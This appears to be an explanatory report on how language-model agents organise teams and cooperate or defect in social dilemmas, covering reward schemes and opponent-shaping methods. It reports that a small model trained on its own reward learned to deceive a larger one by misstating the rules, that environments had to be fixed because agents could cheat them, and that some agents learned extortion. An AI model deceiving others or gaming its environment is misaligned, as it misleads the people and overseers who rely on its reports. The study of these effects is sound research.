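Longer runs could explain most of the rise from 40% to 67% in the share of runs with a review. The average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours during training, which would have raised the share to about 62% even if agents had kept reviewing at the same rate. Better evidence of a new habit is the number of tokens spent on writing and reading reviews, which rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour. Reviewers also rose from 13% to 26% of the CEO's hires.

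The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from about 10% at the start of training to almost 60% near the end. Longer runs would explain a rise to only about 18%. The shared reward makes such help worthwhile. However, General Reasoning counted only plans and offers, not whether useful help followed. The model also didn't become more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt with other agents, for instance, it became more cautious.

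### How much time does a team spend talking?

*Avalon-M1* compares two simple models of what communication costs. Suppose that a line of communication between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each has n − 1 lines, so the share of time that an agent spends communicating is

c(n − 1)

In a tree, every agent except the CEO reports to one other agent, so there are n − 1 lines in the whole team. Each line takes up time at both ends, for a total of 2c(n − 1), and the average agent spends

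2c(n − 1) / n

In a team of nine where each line takes up 3% of an agent's time, full contact means that each agent spends 8 × 3% = 24% of its time communicating. In a tree, the average is 16 × 3% ÷ 9, or about 5.3%. With full contact, a team of 35 agents would have no time left for work, while the average in a tree stays below 6% for a team of any size.

General Reasoning measured the share of working time that Avalon-M1-Mini's teams spent coordinating on long software and betting tasks late in training. It then fitted c separately for each model, which gave 16.2% for the tree and 4.8% for full contact.

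| Agents, including the CEO | Measured | Tree model | Full-contact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 5% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 34% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38% |

The tree model fits much better than the full-contact model. It explains 88% of the variation in coordination time across team sizes, while the full-contact model is less accurate than predicting the average time for every team size.

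But the teams didn't communicate like trees. In a tree with the CEO at the top, much of the communication should pass through the CEO. Specialists spent only about 1% to 3% of their working time communicating with the CEO, whatever the size of the team, and up to 12% communicating with one another in the larger teams. The tree model fits because coordination time rises quickly at first and then levels off, but other patterns of contact could produce the same curve. It also fits better than full contact only if use of the shared archive counts as communication.

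A simpler explanation is that agents were selective about whom they dealt with. In software teams, a specialist gained about one contact for every three teammates added, rather than the three it would have gained by dealing with everyone. Specialists also read the lead's record 15 times as often as an ordinary colleague's.

The most successful runs used a moderate amount of coordination. Small teams did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time on it, and larger teams when they spent 15% to 20%. Teams that hardly coordinated did worse than average, and so did those that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. This doesn't prove that too much coordination caused the poor results, since a difficult problem can also lead a team to coordinate more.

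Larger teams also produced fewer lines of code per agent. Going from one specialist to eight, with a CEO in both cases, multiplied the number of agents by 4.5 but the amount of code by only about 2.3. The amount of code roughly quadrupled on open-ended tasks, where many strategies can work, but didn't quite double on tasks with a fixed specification. More code isn't necessarily better code, but it makes sense that eight specialists find more to do when the task has no fixed endpoint.

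### How much of the organisation was learned?

The team could learn how to organise itself, but General Reasoning gave it a CEO, a tool for reporting to the CEO and a penalty for hiring too few agents. Before reinforcement learning, General Reasoning also fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2. The base model would already have been trained on a lot of text about companies, lead engineers and code review.

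A hierarchy can also appear without any training for teamwork, as when a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 settled into two tiers. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), fifty agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had to build a civilisation in Minecraft and were given a directory of one another's names. Ada, the agent at the top of the list, became the leader. The others asked her for approval, and she wrote the plan for the colony.

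The best evidence that Avalon-M1-Mini learned its organisation is how that organisation changed during training, especially on tasks the model hadn't trained on. On EdgeBench, lead roles rose from about 2% of hires to 8.2%. On three software benchmarks, the share of plans that divided the work by component fell from 62% to 17%. Changes on the training tasks alone could have come from changes in the training conditions. The deadline grew longer, and General Reasoning added new environments and made 305 fixes to environments that had bugs or let agents cheat. The same changes on separate benchmarks suggest that the model had learned new habits.

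It is harder to tell whether the habits spread because they worked. Training gives every token in a run the same advantage, so it reinforces everything that happens in a successful run, including things that made no difference. For example, lead engineers appeared mainly in software, but the eight-hire teams gained almost nothing on the software benchmarks. General Reasoning didn't test what happens when the CEO can't hire a lead.

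The hiring penalty may even have encouraged this structure. Code is hard to divide, so a single agent may often be the best choice, but a CEO with a hiring budget loses reward if it works alone. Having one agent do most of the building while the rest test and review avoids the penalty and stays close to working alone. This is a guess, but removing the penalty would test it. If the CEO then stopped hiring for software tasks, the hierarchy would look more like a way to avoid the penalty than evidence that the agents had learned to work well as a team.

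The most important missing comparison is with a model trained only as a single agent, in the same environments and with the same amount of computation, which General Reasoning says it couldn't afford. About 90% of Avalon-M1-Mini's training tokens came from team runs, so it had relatively little practice at working alone. A model trained only alone might do better by itself, and copies of it might also make a good team. Zeng and colleagues found that such copies often matched teams trained together, though they used much smaller models and fixed roles.

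The results also come from a single training run of 200 updates, which used far less computation than the leading developers use for reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have replicated it yet. General Reasoning plans to release the weights, the environments and the software that runs the teams, so other researchers should be able to check the trained teams' behaviour without repeating the training.

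## What do language models do when cooperation costs them something?

In games where agents have separate rewards, an agent can often gain by letting the others down, which it can't do when the team shares one reward. Researchers have tested how language models behave in such games with no training for the game, after training each agent on its own reward, and, in the case of Avalon-M1-Mini, after training on a team's reward.

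### Shared fisheries and common pots

An early test was GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which agents draw on a common resource such as a fishery. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If one agent takes 20, it doubles its catch that month, but only 40 tonnes remain, and they grow back to 80. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models kept using up the resource despite good intentions.

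Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied the reverse problem, contributing to a common pot. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how many tokens to contribute, and the game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Their seven agents played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven use one pot, each token contributed is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor.

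In each round, the agents could join a group whose members reward or punish one another. A punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three. Counting the 20 extra tokens for rewards and punishments, an agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
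|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than ordinary models. But when o3-mini reasoned for longer, it contributed more and earned less, probably because its agents punished one another more. They gave 0.88 punishments for every reward at high reasoning effort, and 0.22 at low effort.

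### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in more than their reasoning, so a better test is to vary the reasoning in a single model. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4o in a one-round, four-player public goods game. Five or six steps of reasoning cut the cooperation rate by about 60%, and with 15 steps the model cooperated in a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its decision also made it less cooperative.

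Newer models defect even without reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In single-round games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

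The prompts may matter as much. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, which in a one-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Their result therefore shows that newer models follow this instruction competently, but not what the models would do if they chose their own goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closer to testing that.

The same selfish instruction produced a lot of cooperation once the rules made cooperation worthwhile. One such rule is a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a contract could require a lone defector to give the cooperator 3 of its 5 points. Cooperating then earns 3 points whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Another rule lets agents hand their decision to a mediator, which might cooperate only if both players use it.

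In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Rule added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record visible | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. They mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with contracts, mediators or a fixed partner. The averages fell to 0.02 without any of these rules.

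Reasoning seems to help models find what the rules and the prompt reward. In a one-round dilemma that is usually defection, but reasoning doesn't push models towards defection in every game.

### One word before the hunt

In a stag hunt, an agent has no reason to betray the others but may not trust them to cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a four-player version, with a different open model as each player. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts stag while another player hunts hare gets nothing. Stag is the better choice only if an agent thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will choose it. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to choose stag.

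In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, groups of agents never cooperated without communication. When each agent could send the others one word before choosing, the word was usually "stag", and the published cooperation rate rose to 48.3%.

The true rate for mixed groups was probably twice the reported 48.3%. For groups of two pairs of related models that could communicate, the same table gives 50%, yet every player earned 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all of them hunted stag every time. The paper's appendix gives 100% for these groups. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, cites the mixed-group result as 96.7%, which is double 48.3% allowing for rounding.

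The follow-up also shows that this trust breaks easily. El Mir and colleagues made one of the four agents say "stag" and then hunt hare in all five rounds. The group could no longer succeed, and the share of the other agents choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. In the main experiment, Qwen and Llama agents mostly kept hunting stag anyway and averaged 0.45 points a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched to hare and averaged 2.42.

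Cooperation could also break down when no agent lied. In one condition, each agent saw messages from only two of the three others. When the prompt told them this, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention it, they did so in every round, so the missing message alone didn't cause the breakdown. El Mir and colleagues think the warning made agents treat the unseen player's intentions as a risk. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the warning's effect, because the second prompt also left out the number of players, so agents had no indication that a message was missing.

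### Lessons that made groups poorer

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a *curriculum*, a series of games that gets harder. The agents played short prisoner's dilemmas, first in pairs and then in groups of four, followed by a public goods game. The final test was a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which went into the agents' prompts for the next game. The models' weights never changed, so this was in-context learning.

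| Preparation for the final game | Average tokens earned |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only, with a lesson | 199.0 |
| All the games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum, with lessons | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum cut earnings by 27.4%. Players who contributed nothing and punished nobody would have earned 200 tokens each, so groups given the full curriculum must have lost at least 46 tokens per player to punishment.

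The lessons in the curriculum caused the harm. One lesson, drawn from a three-round game, recommended defecting from the first round, and agents applied it to a longer game in which cooperation could have benefited them. Madmoun and Lahlou found such "learned pessimism" in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum, and in less than 5% when the lessons contained only neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully. They didn't try a curriculum that began with games in which cooperation succeeds, so their result doesn't show that curricula are harmful in general.

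### Training each agent on its own reward

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't recall the textbook answer. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking, while the third, *Trust-and-Split*, required them to talk.

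In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The game then reveals both hands and both requests.

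Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so the coins are worth more to Alice. If they tell each other their hands, Alice can ask for ten and Bob for none. Alice then gets 100 points and Bob gets nothing, but Bob can expect the same favour when the hands are reversed. If both ask for ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob.

Each player has the winning hand half the time on average. A cooperative player asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, while a greedy player always asks for ten.

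| | Partner cooperative | Partner greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 50 | 25 |
| **Greedy** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation. A player gains 2.5 points a round by being greedy, whatever the partner does, and the partner loses 25.

Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train the models against copies of themselves. They compared games that began from the same random seed to reduce the effect of luck. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began more cooperative and lost that cooperation. In the other two games, the Qwen models became more cooperative before turning greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without this initial rise in cooperation.

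Repeating the game didn't prevent this, even though a player can punish a greedy partner in later rounds. GRPO reinforces whatever earned more against the partner's current behaviour. If the partner hasn't yet learned to retaliate, asking for more coins earns more, and both copies learn to ask for more. Knowing which round is last could also encourage greed, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when the number of rounds was random.

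Models learned to cooperate when Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the two players' combined points. These agents averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum, when they played each other in Trust-and-Split. But they were easy to exploit, and scored 17.5 points when playing a greedy agent, which scored 50.6. A method called Advantage Alignment aims to train agents that cooperate without being exploited.

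### How a small model fooled a larger one

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents usually told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them little, since their partner would ask for all ten anyway.

A model has a reason to lie when its opponent responds to messages. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 updates, the small model began to gain points that would otherwise have gone to the larger one, sometimes by misstating the rules. If it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer.

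GPT-OSS-120B accepted claims like this. In one example, it worked through the arithmetic without considering whether the other player was lying. Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result in a single run, after about 150 updates. These results show that an agent can learn to deceive when its only reward is its own points. Because both opponents were set to low reasoning effort, the results don't show that a stronger model, or the same models reasoning for longer, would be fooled.

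### After training on a team's reward

General Reasoning tested Avalon-M1-Mini's cooperation at ten points in training, from update 50 to update 200, using games it hadn't trained on. *Avalon-M1* reports no simple trend towards selfishness or generosity.

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their tokens at update 50, 81% at update 100, 31% at update 150 and 51% at update 200. Groups always started the game generously, but later in training their contributions tended to collapse over the rounds. From update 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at update 100. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

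Cooperation declined more clearly in the stag hunt. Eight agents played three rounds, and at least six had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing hare earned a guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, about 24% of rounds would have succeeded, but 49% did. Trust therefore probably broke down in some groups but not in others.

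The agents' reasoning was about risk. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, while openly selfish language didn't increase. At update 180, for example, one agent noted that only four agents had chosen stag in the previous round and decided that hare was safer. Such caution can be self-fulfilling, because each agent that switches to hare makes stag riskier for the others.

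General Reasoning also ran three other games:

- **Fishery:** Agents knew the sustainable quota and asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times that amount. The stock never collapsed.
- **Rival teams:** The share of tokens spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents mostly kept the savings or gave them to their own team. A pool that benefited both teams never received more than 1%.
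- **Self-sacrifice:** Two of eight crew members had to leave, and die, so that the air would last for the rest. Enough agents left in every run up to update 190. At update 200, two of the 30 runs failed after most of the agents picked by lottery refused to go.

We can't tell whether training on a team's reward caused these changes, because we have no comparable model trained alone and no results from before update 50. The caution in the stag hunt, for instance, could have come from the betting and trading tasks, where the advantage formula discouraged risky play.

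### How far do friendly habits go?

Many models start out willing to cooperate, presumably because of the text they learned from and later training in social norms, but this willingness is easy to change. A few pessimistic lessons in the prompt weakened it, and training on individual rewards removed it in every model that Piche and colleagues tried. Avalon-M1-Mini's results are more mixed, since its agents kept contributing when others could punish them but became less willing to trust others in the stag hunt.

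A one-word message can be enough for agents to cooperate when they only need to trust one another. Contracts and punishment look more reliable when an agent gains by breaking its word, but enforcement can reduce agents' payoffs, as o3-mini's punishments and the curriculum groups' losses show. Contracts also need an enforcer, and in Tewolde and colleagues' tests the game enforced them automatically.

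These results don't show that team rewards preserve cooperation better than individual ones, because Piche and colleagues used much smaller models and tested them on the games they were trained on, while Avalon-M1-Mini was tested on games that were new to it. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model with each kind of reward and test both versions on the same unfamiliar games.

The evidence on individual rewards also comes only from two-player games. Reciprocity should be easiest there, because an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that defected. In an eight-player public goods game, withholding a contribution hurts all seven other players, including any that contributed. Ordinary training will therefore probably have trouble producing cooperation in larger groups too, unless agents can punish individuals or choose their partners. But larger groups can also develop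 leaders and reputations, and Piche and colleagues' experiments don't test training under those conditions.

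## Can self-interested agents be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

Rewarding two players for their combined points makes language models cooperate, but it also leaves them defenceless against a greedy partner. This happened to the agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way in Trust-and-Split, a game in which players divide coins.

The combined reward gives an agent little reason to retaliate against a greedy partner. A player retaliates in this game by asking for all ten coins with the losing hand. If the greedy partner also asks for ten, the combined score falls from 100 to 55. Retaliating could still be worthwhile if it taught the partner to share, but the partner in training is a copy of the agent and learns to share anyway. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found the same weakness in small networks. Their agents, trained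 on summed rewards, kept cooperating in a bargaining game even when the other side took as much as it could.

These agents don't reciprocate, and prompting a model to do so only partly works. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit for tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. This worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

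### Looking one update ahead

One of the main benefits of retaliating is that the other agent may learn to behave better, but ordinary training ignores this. *Opponent shaping* methods choose actions partly for their effect on what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first such method, LOLA.

An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

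V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, η is the size of that step, and ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which the opponent's return rises fastest. That direction depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it. If agent 1 starts to answer defection with defection, defecting earns the opponent less, so the opponent's next update moves it towards cooperation and agent 1 gains.

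Foerster and colleagues tested this on agents with only five parameters each: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 a round, and mutual defection gave −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit for tat. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it did better than its opponent (−1.28 against −1.54) but worse than it did with another LOLA agent.

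A LOLA agent needs a matrix to work out how its own parameters affect the opponent's learning step, with one entry for each pairing of its parameters with the opponent's. The matrix has 25 entries for Foerster and colleagues' agents. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, the full matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

LOLA also needs to know the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from behaviour in the Coin Game, where picking up a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. About 80% of the coins agents picked up were their own colour when they had the true parameters, but only about 60% were when they used estimates, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour. Finally, LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which, as *COLA* (2022) points out, is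 wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet.

### Reciprocity in one extra term

Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, assumes that the opponent is trying to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher returns. It doesn't simulate the opponent's next update. Suppose Bob does something that leaves Alice better off than she expected, and she wants him to do it again. If she then does something that benefits him, his earlier action will have led to a higher return, and he will learn to repeat it. If he leaves her worse off, she can discourage him by making sure he does badly afterwards.

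The method builds this into the advantage that training uses. Agent 1's adjusted advantage in round t is

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

The first term, A₁(t), is agent 1's ordinary advantage. A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the round went well for that agent. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done so far, and recent rounds count for more because γ is below 1. The weight β controls the strength of the extra term. When β is zero, only ordinary training remains.

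Take γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and suppose that only the previous round had a nonzero advantage. Cooperating now gives agent 1 an advantage of −0.5 relative to its baseline and gives its partner +1. If agent 1's previous advantage was −2, the bracket is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. The extra term is then 0.9 × 1 × −1.8 = −1.62, and the total is −2.12. If the previous advantage was +2, the extra term is +1.62 and the total is +1.12.

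| Agent 1's move | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Total after a past −2 | Total after a past +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | −2.12 | +1.12 |
| Defect | +0.5 | −1 | +2.12 | −1.12 |

Ordinary training would use only the agent's own advantage, so it would make defection more likely after both good and bad experiences. Advantage Alignment makes defection more likely after a bad experience and cooperation more likely after a good one. Because the agent can read the history of the game, it can learn to tell the two situations apart, and the resulting strategy resembles tit for tat.

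Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions, and that the extra term averages to zero at a Nash equilibrium. This guarantees that the method won't disturb a stable cooperative outcome. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the extra term can't pull two agents out of mutual defection once they have fully settled into it. It has to take effect earlier in training.

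### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Every token in a turn gets that turn's adjusted advantage. In about half of the games, the agent plays against a saved earlier version of itself instead of the current one. The researchers trained eight agents on each game. The table gives points per round in Trust-and-Split.

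| Training | With a similar agent | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation but are harder to exploit. Against a greedy opponent, they score only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would, whereas the combined-reward agents score 10 points less.

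Opponents score higher against Advantage Alignment agents by cooperating than by being greedy. A greedy opponent gets 30.0 points a round, an unconditional cooperator gets 37.1, and another Advantage Alignment agent gets 41.6. To test whether a learner would discover this, Piche and colleagues kept the Advantage Alignment agents fixed and trained new agents against them with ordinary GRPO. The new agents learned to cooperate, although the same kind of training had taught a model to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. This is good evidence of robustness, but a different learning method might still find an exploit that GRPO missed.

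The agents are not especially fair. Against the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. The gap was larger in the game of dividing hats, books and balls without talking, at 134 to 102.7. This follows from the aim of maximising the agent's own return, since a partner that never retaliates gives the agent no reason to take less.

Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times. The table shows average rewards when the trained agents played each other, with the reward for pure greed in the last row.

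| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier copies as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term is essential in all three games. Playing against earlier copies matters when dividing items, perhaps because an agent that meets only its latest self can become greedy unchecked. The comparison within groups matters in Trust-and-Split, where much of a player's score depends on the hands it gets. Games in a group share the same hands, so subtracting the group's average removes most of that luck. Without this step, an agent could blame its partner for a bad hand and learn to punish partners that had done nothing wrong. Piche and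 colleagues themselves explain the benefit more generally, as a reduction in noise.

### Where it failed

Two of the eight agents in Trust-and-Split ended up greedy. If those two earned the greedy score of 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the average of 41.6 in the table isn't typical of either group. Two of the eight also failed when dividing items, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own text during generation drifted from those the training software calculated. The updates then became unreliable, and the model increasingly ignored the required answer format.

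When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B instead of Qwen, all three Trust-and-Split runs broke down after roughly 400 updates and produced malformed text. They reused Qwen's settings without tuning them for Olmo, so the method may still work with Olmo, but for now the positive results come from one model family.

The weight β also has to be tuned, and the three games needed three different values, from 0.5 to 2. If β is too small, agents become greedy, as they do in ordinary training, but if it is too large, an agent can raise the extra term by doing badly itself, because a poor record multiplied by a bad round for the partner gives a positive number.

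All of these experiments had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which multiplies the agent's record by the sum of everyone else's advantages. That record doesn't show who caused a bad round. If one member of a group of eight defects, the formula rewards each victim for harming all seven other members, including those that cooperated. A group may still do better than it would with ordinary training. Duque and colleagues trained small networks to harvest apples that grow back only if others remain nearby, and tested five copies alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a standard exploiter scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, and none of the other methods scored above 0.94.

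### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues at Google got self-interested agents to cooperate without adding anything to the advantage. They used the mixed pool of opponents described earlier, half other learners and half random fixed strategies, with no labels to tell them apart. They explain the result as a chain of three steps and tested each step separately.

**Adaptation.** Training against the random strategies alone was enough to make a network adapt to its opponent within a game.

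**Extortion.** Weis and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second one against it. The second network learned to exploit the first one's habit of adapting. *Extortion* here means playing so that the other side does best by cooperating, while the extorter takes most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them works like this:

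| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always defects ends up with 1 point a round. One that always cooperates gets about 1.91, because the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Always cooperating is the partner's best reply, but it gives the extorter about 3.73 points a round. In the long run, whatever the partner does, the extorter gains three times as much over mutual defection as the partner does.

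**Mutual extortion.** Two extorters of this kind end up defecting against each other and get 1 point each. Either could score higher by cooperating more, since that is the best reply to an extorter. When Weis and colleagues trained two of their extorting networks against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training updates.

In the full experiment, all three steps happen together. The random strategies keep the networks adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other leads to cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had studied this mechanism with two kinds of agent. Some were ordinary learners that updated often, and others updated rarely and could observe several of those updates. Weis and colleagues show that one network can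 fill both roles, because it adapts within each game and learns more slowly through its weights.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. One was to remove the random strategies, so the networks no longer needed to become adaptable. The other was to tell each network which opponent it faced, so it no longer had to infer this from the opponent's moves and other learners were less able to extort it. Surprisingly, the extra information left the networks worse off, which is strong evidence for the proposed explanation.

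The mechanism isn't fully reliable even in this simple game. With A2C, a standard learning algorithm, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation but later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

### Would a mixed pool work for language models?

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with a 128-dimensional memory to play only the prisoner's dilemma, although VentureBeat described the method as training "an LLM agent". Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO. These experiments don't test his prediction, which is about language models.

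There is some reason to expect it to work, because language models already adapt to what they read and may not need the random strategies to teach them the first step. But in Piche and colleagues' experiment without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents still became greedy, even though they also played about half their games against opponents other than their current selves. Those opponents were earlier copies of the agents, which probably behaved much more alike than random strategies do. The games also lasted 10 rounds instead of 100, which left less time to identify an opponent and respond. A direct test would add a varied set of fixed strategies to Piche and colleagues' set-up and make the games longer.

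### Shaping a language model that keeps learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests shaping on language models. In its method, ShapeLLM, an agent called the *shaper* plays five games of 20 rounds against an opponent. The opponent updates its weights after each game to earn more in that game. The shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward, so it can learn to give up points early if this teaches the opponent to play in a way that earns the shaper more later. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far.

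Both agents were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The table compares a pair of ordinary learners with a pair made up of a shaper and an ordinary learner. For every game, the second-to-last column shows the shaper's score and the last column shows its opponent's.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
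| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and the shaper learned to go straight until its opponent gave way. In the stag hunt, 90% of the pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper was rewarded only for its own points in both games. It helped its opponent in the stag hunt because the same outcome is best for both players.

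In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper left its opponent worse off than an extorter would. An extorter leaves its partner at least slightly better off for cooperating, but this opponent scored 0.10 when it could have scored at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while and then slowly withdrew the rest of its cooperation. The opponent may have kept cooperating because by then it almost never tried defecting, so it had little chance to learn that defecting would score higher. If so, an opponent that explored more might escape exploitation.

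Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the extra information in the prompt didn't produce shaping by itself. But they used only one small model, and each move was a single token, with no conversation. Their results also don't show what happens when two shapers meet, which is when Weis and colleagues' account predicts cooperation.

### What each method needs from the other agents

| Method | Information about others during training | Assumption about others | Tested on language models |
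|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters and payoffs, or estimates of them | They take one ordinary learning step | No |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards | They favour actions that pay them more | Yes |
| Mixed pool | Moves only | They are varied, and some are also learning | No |
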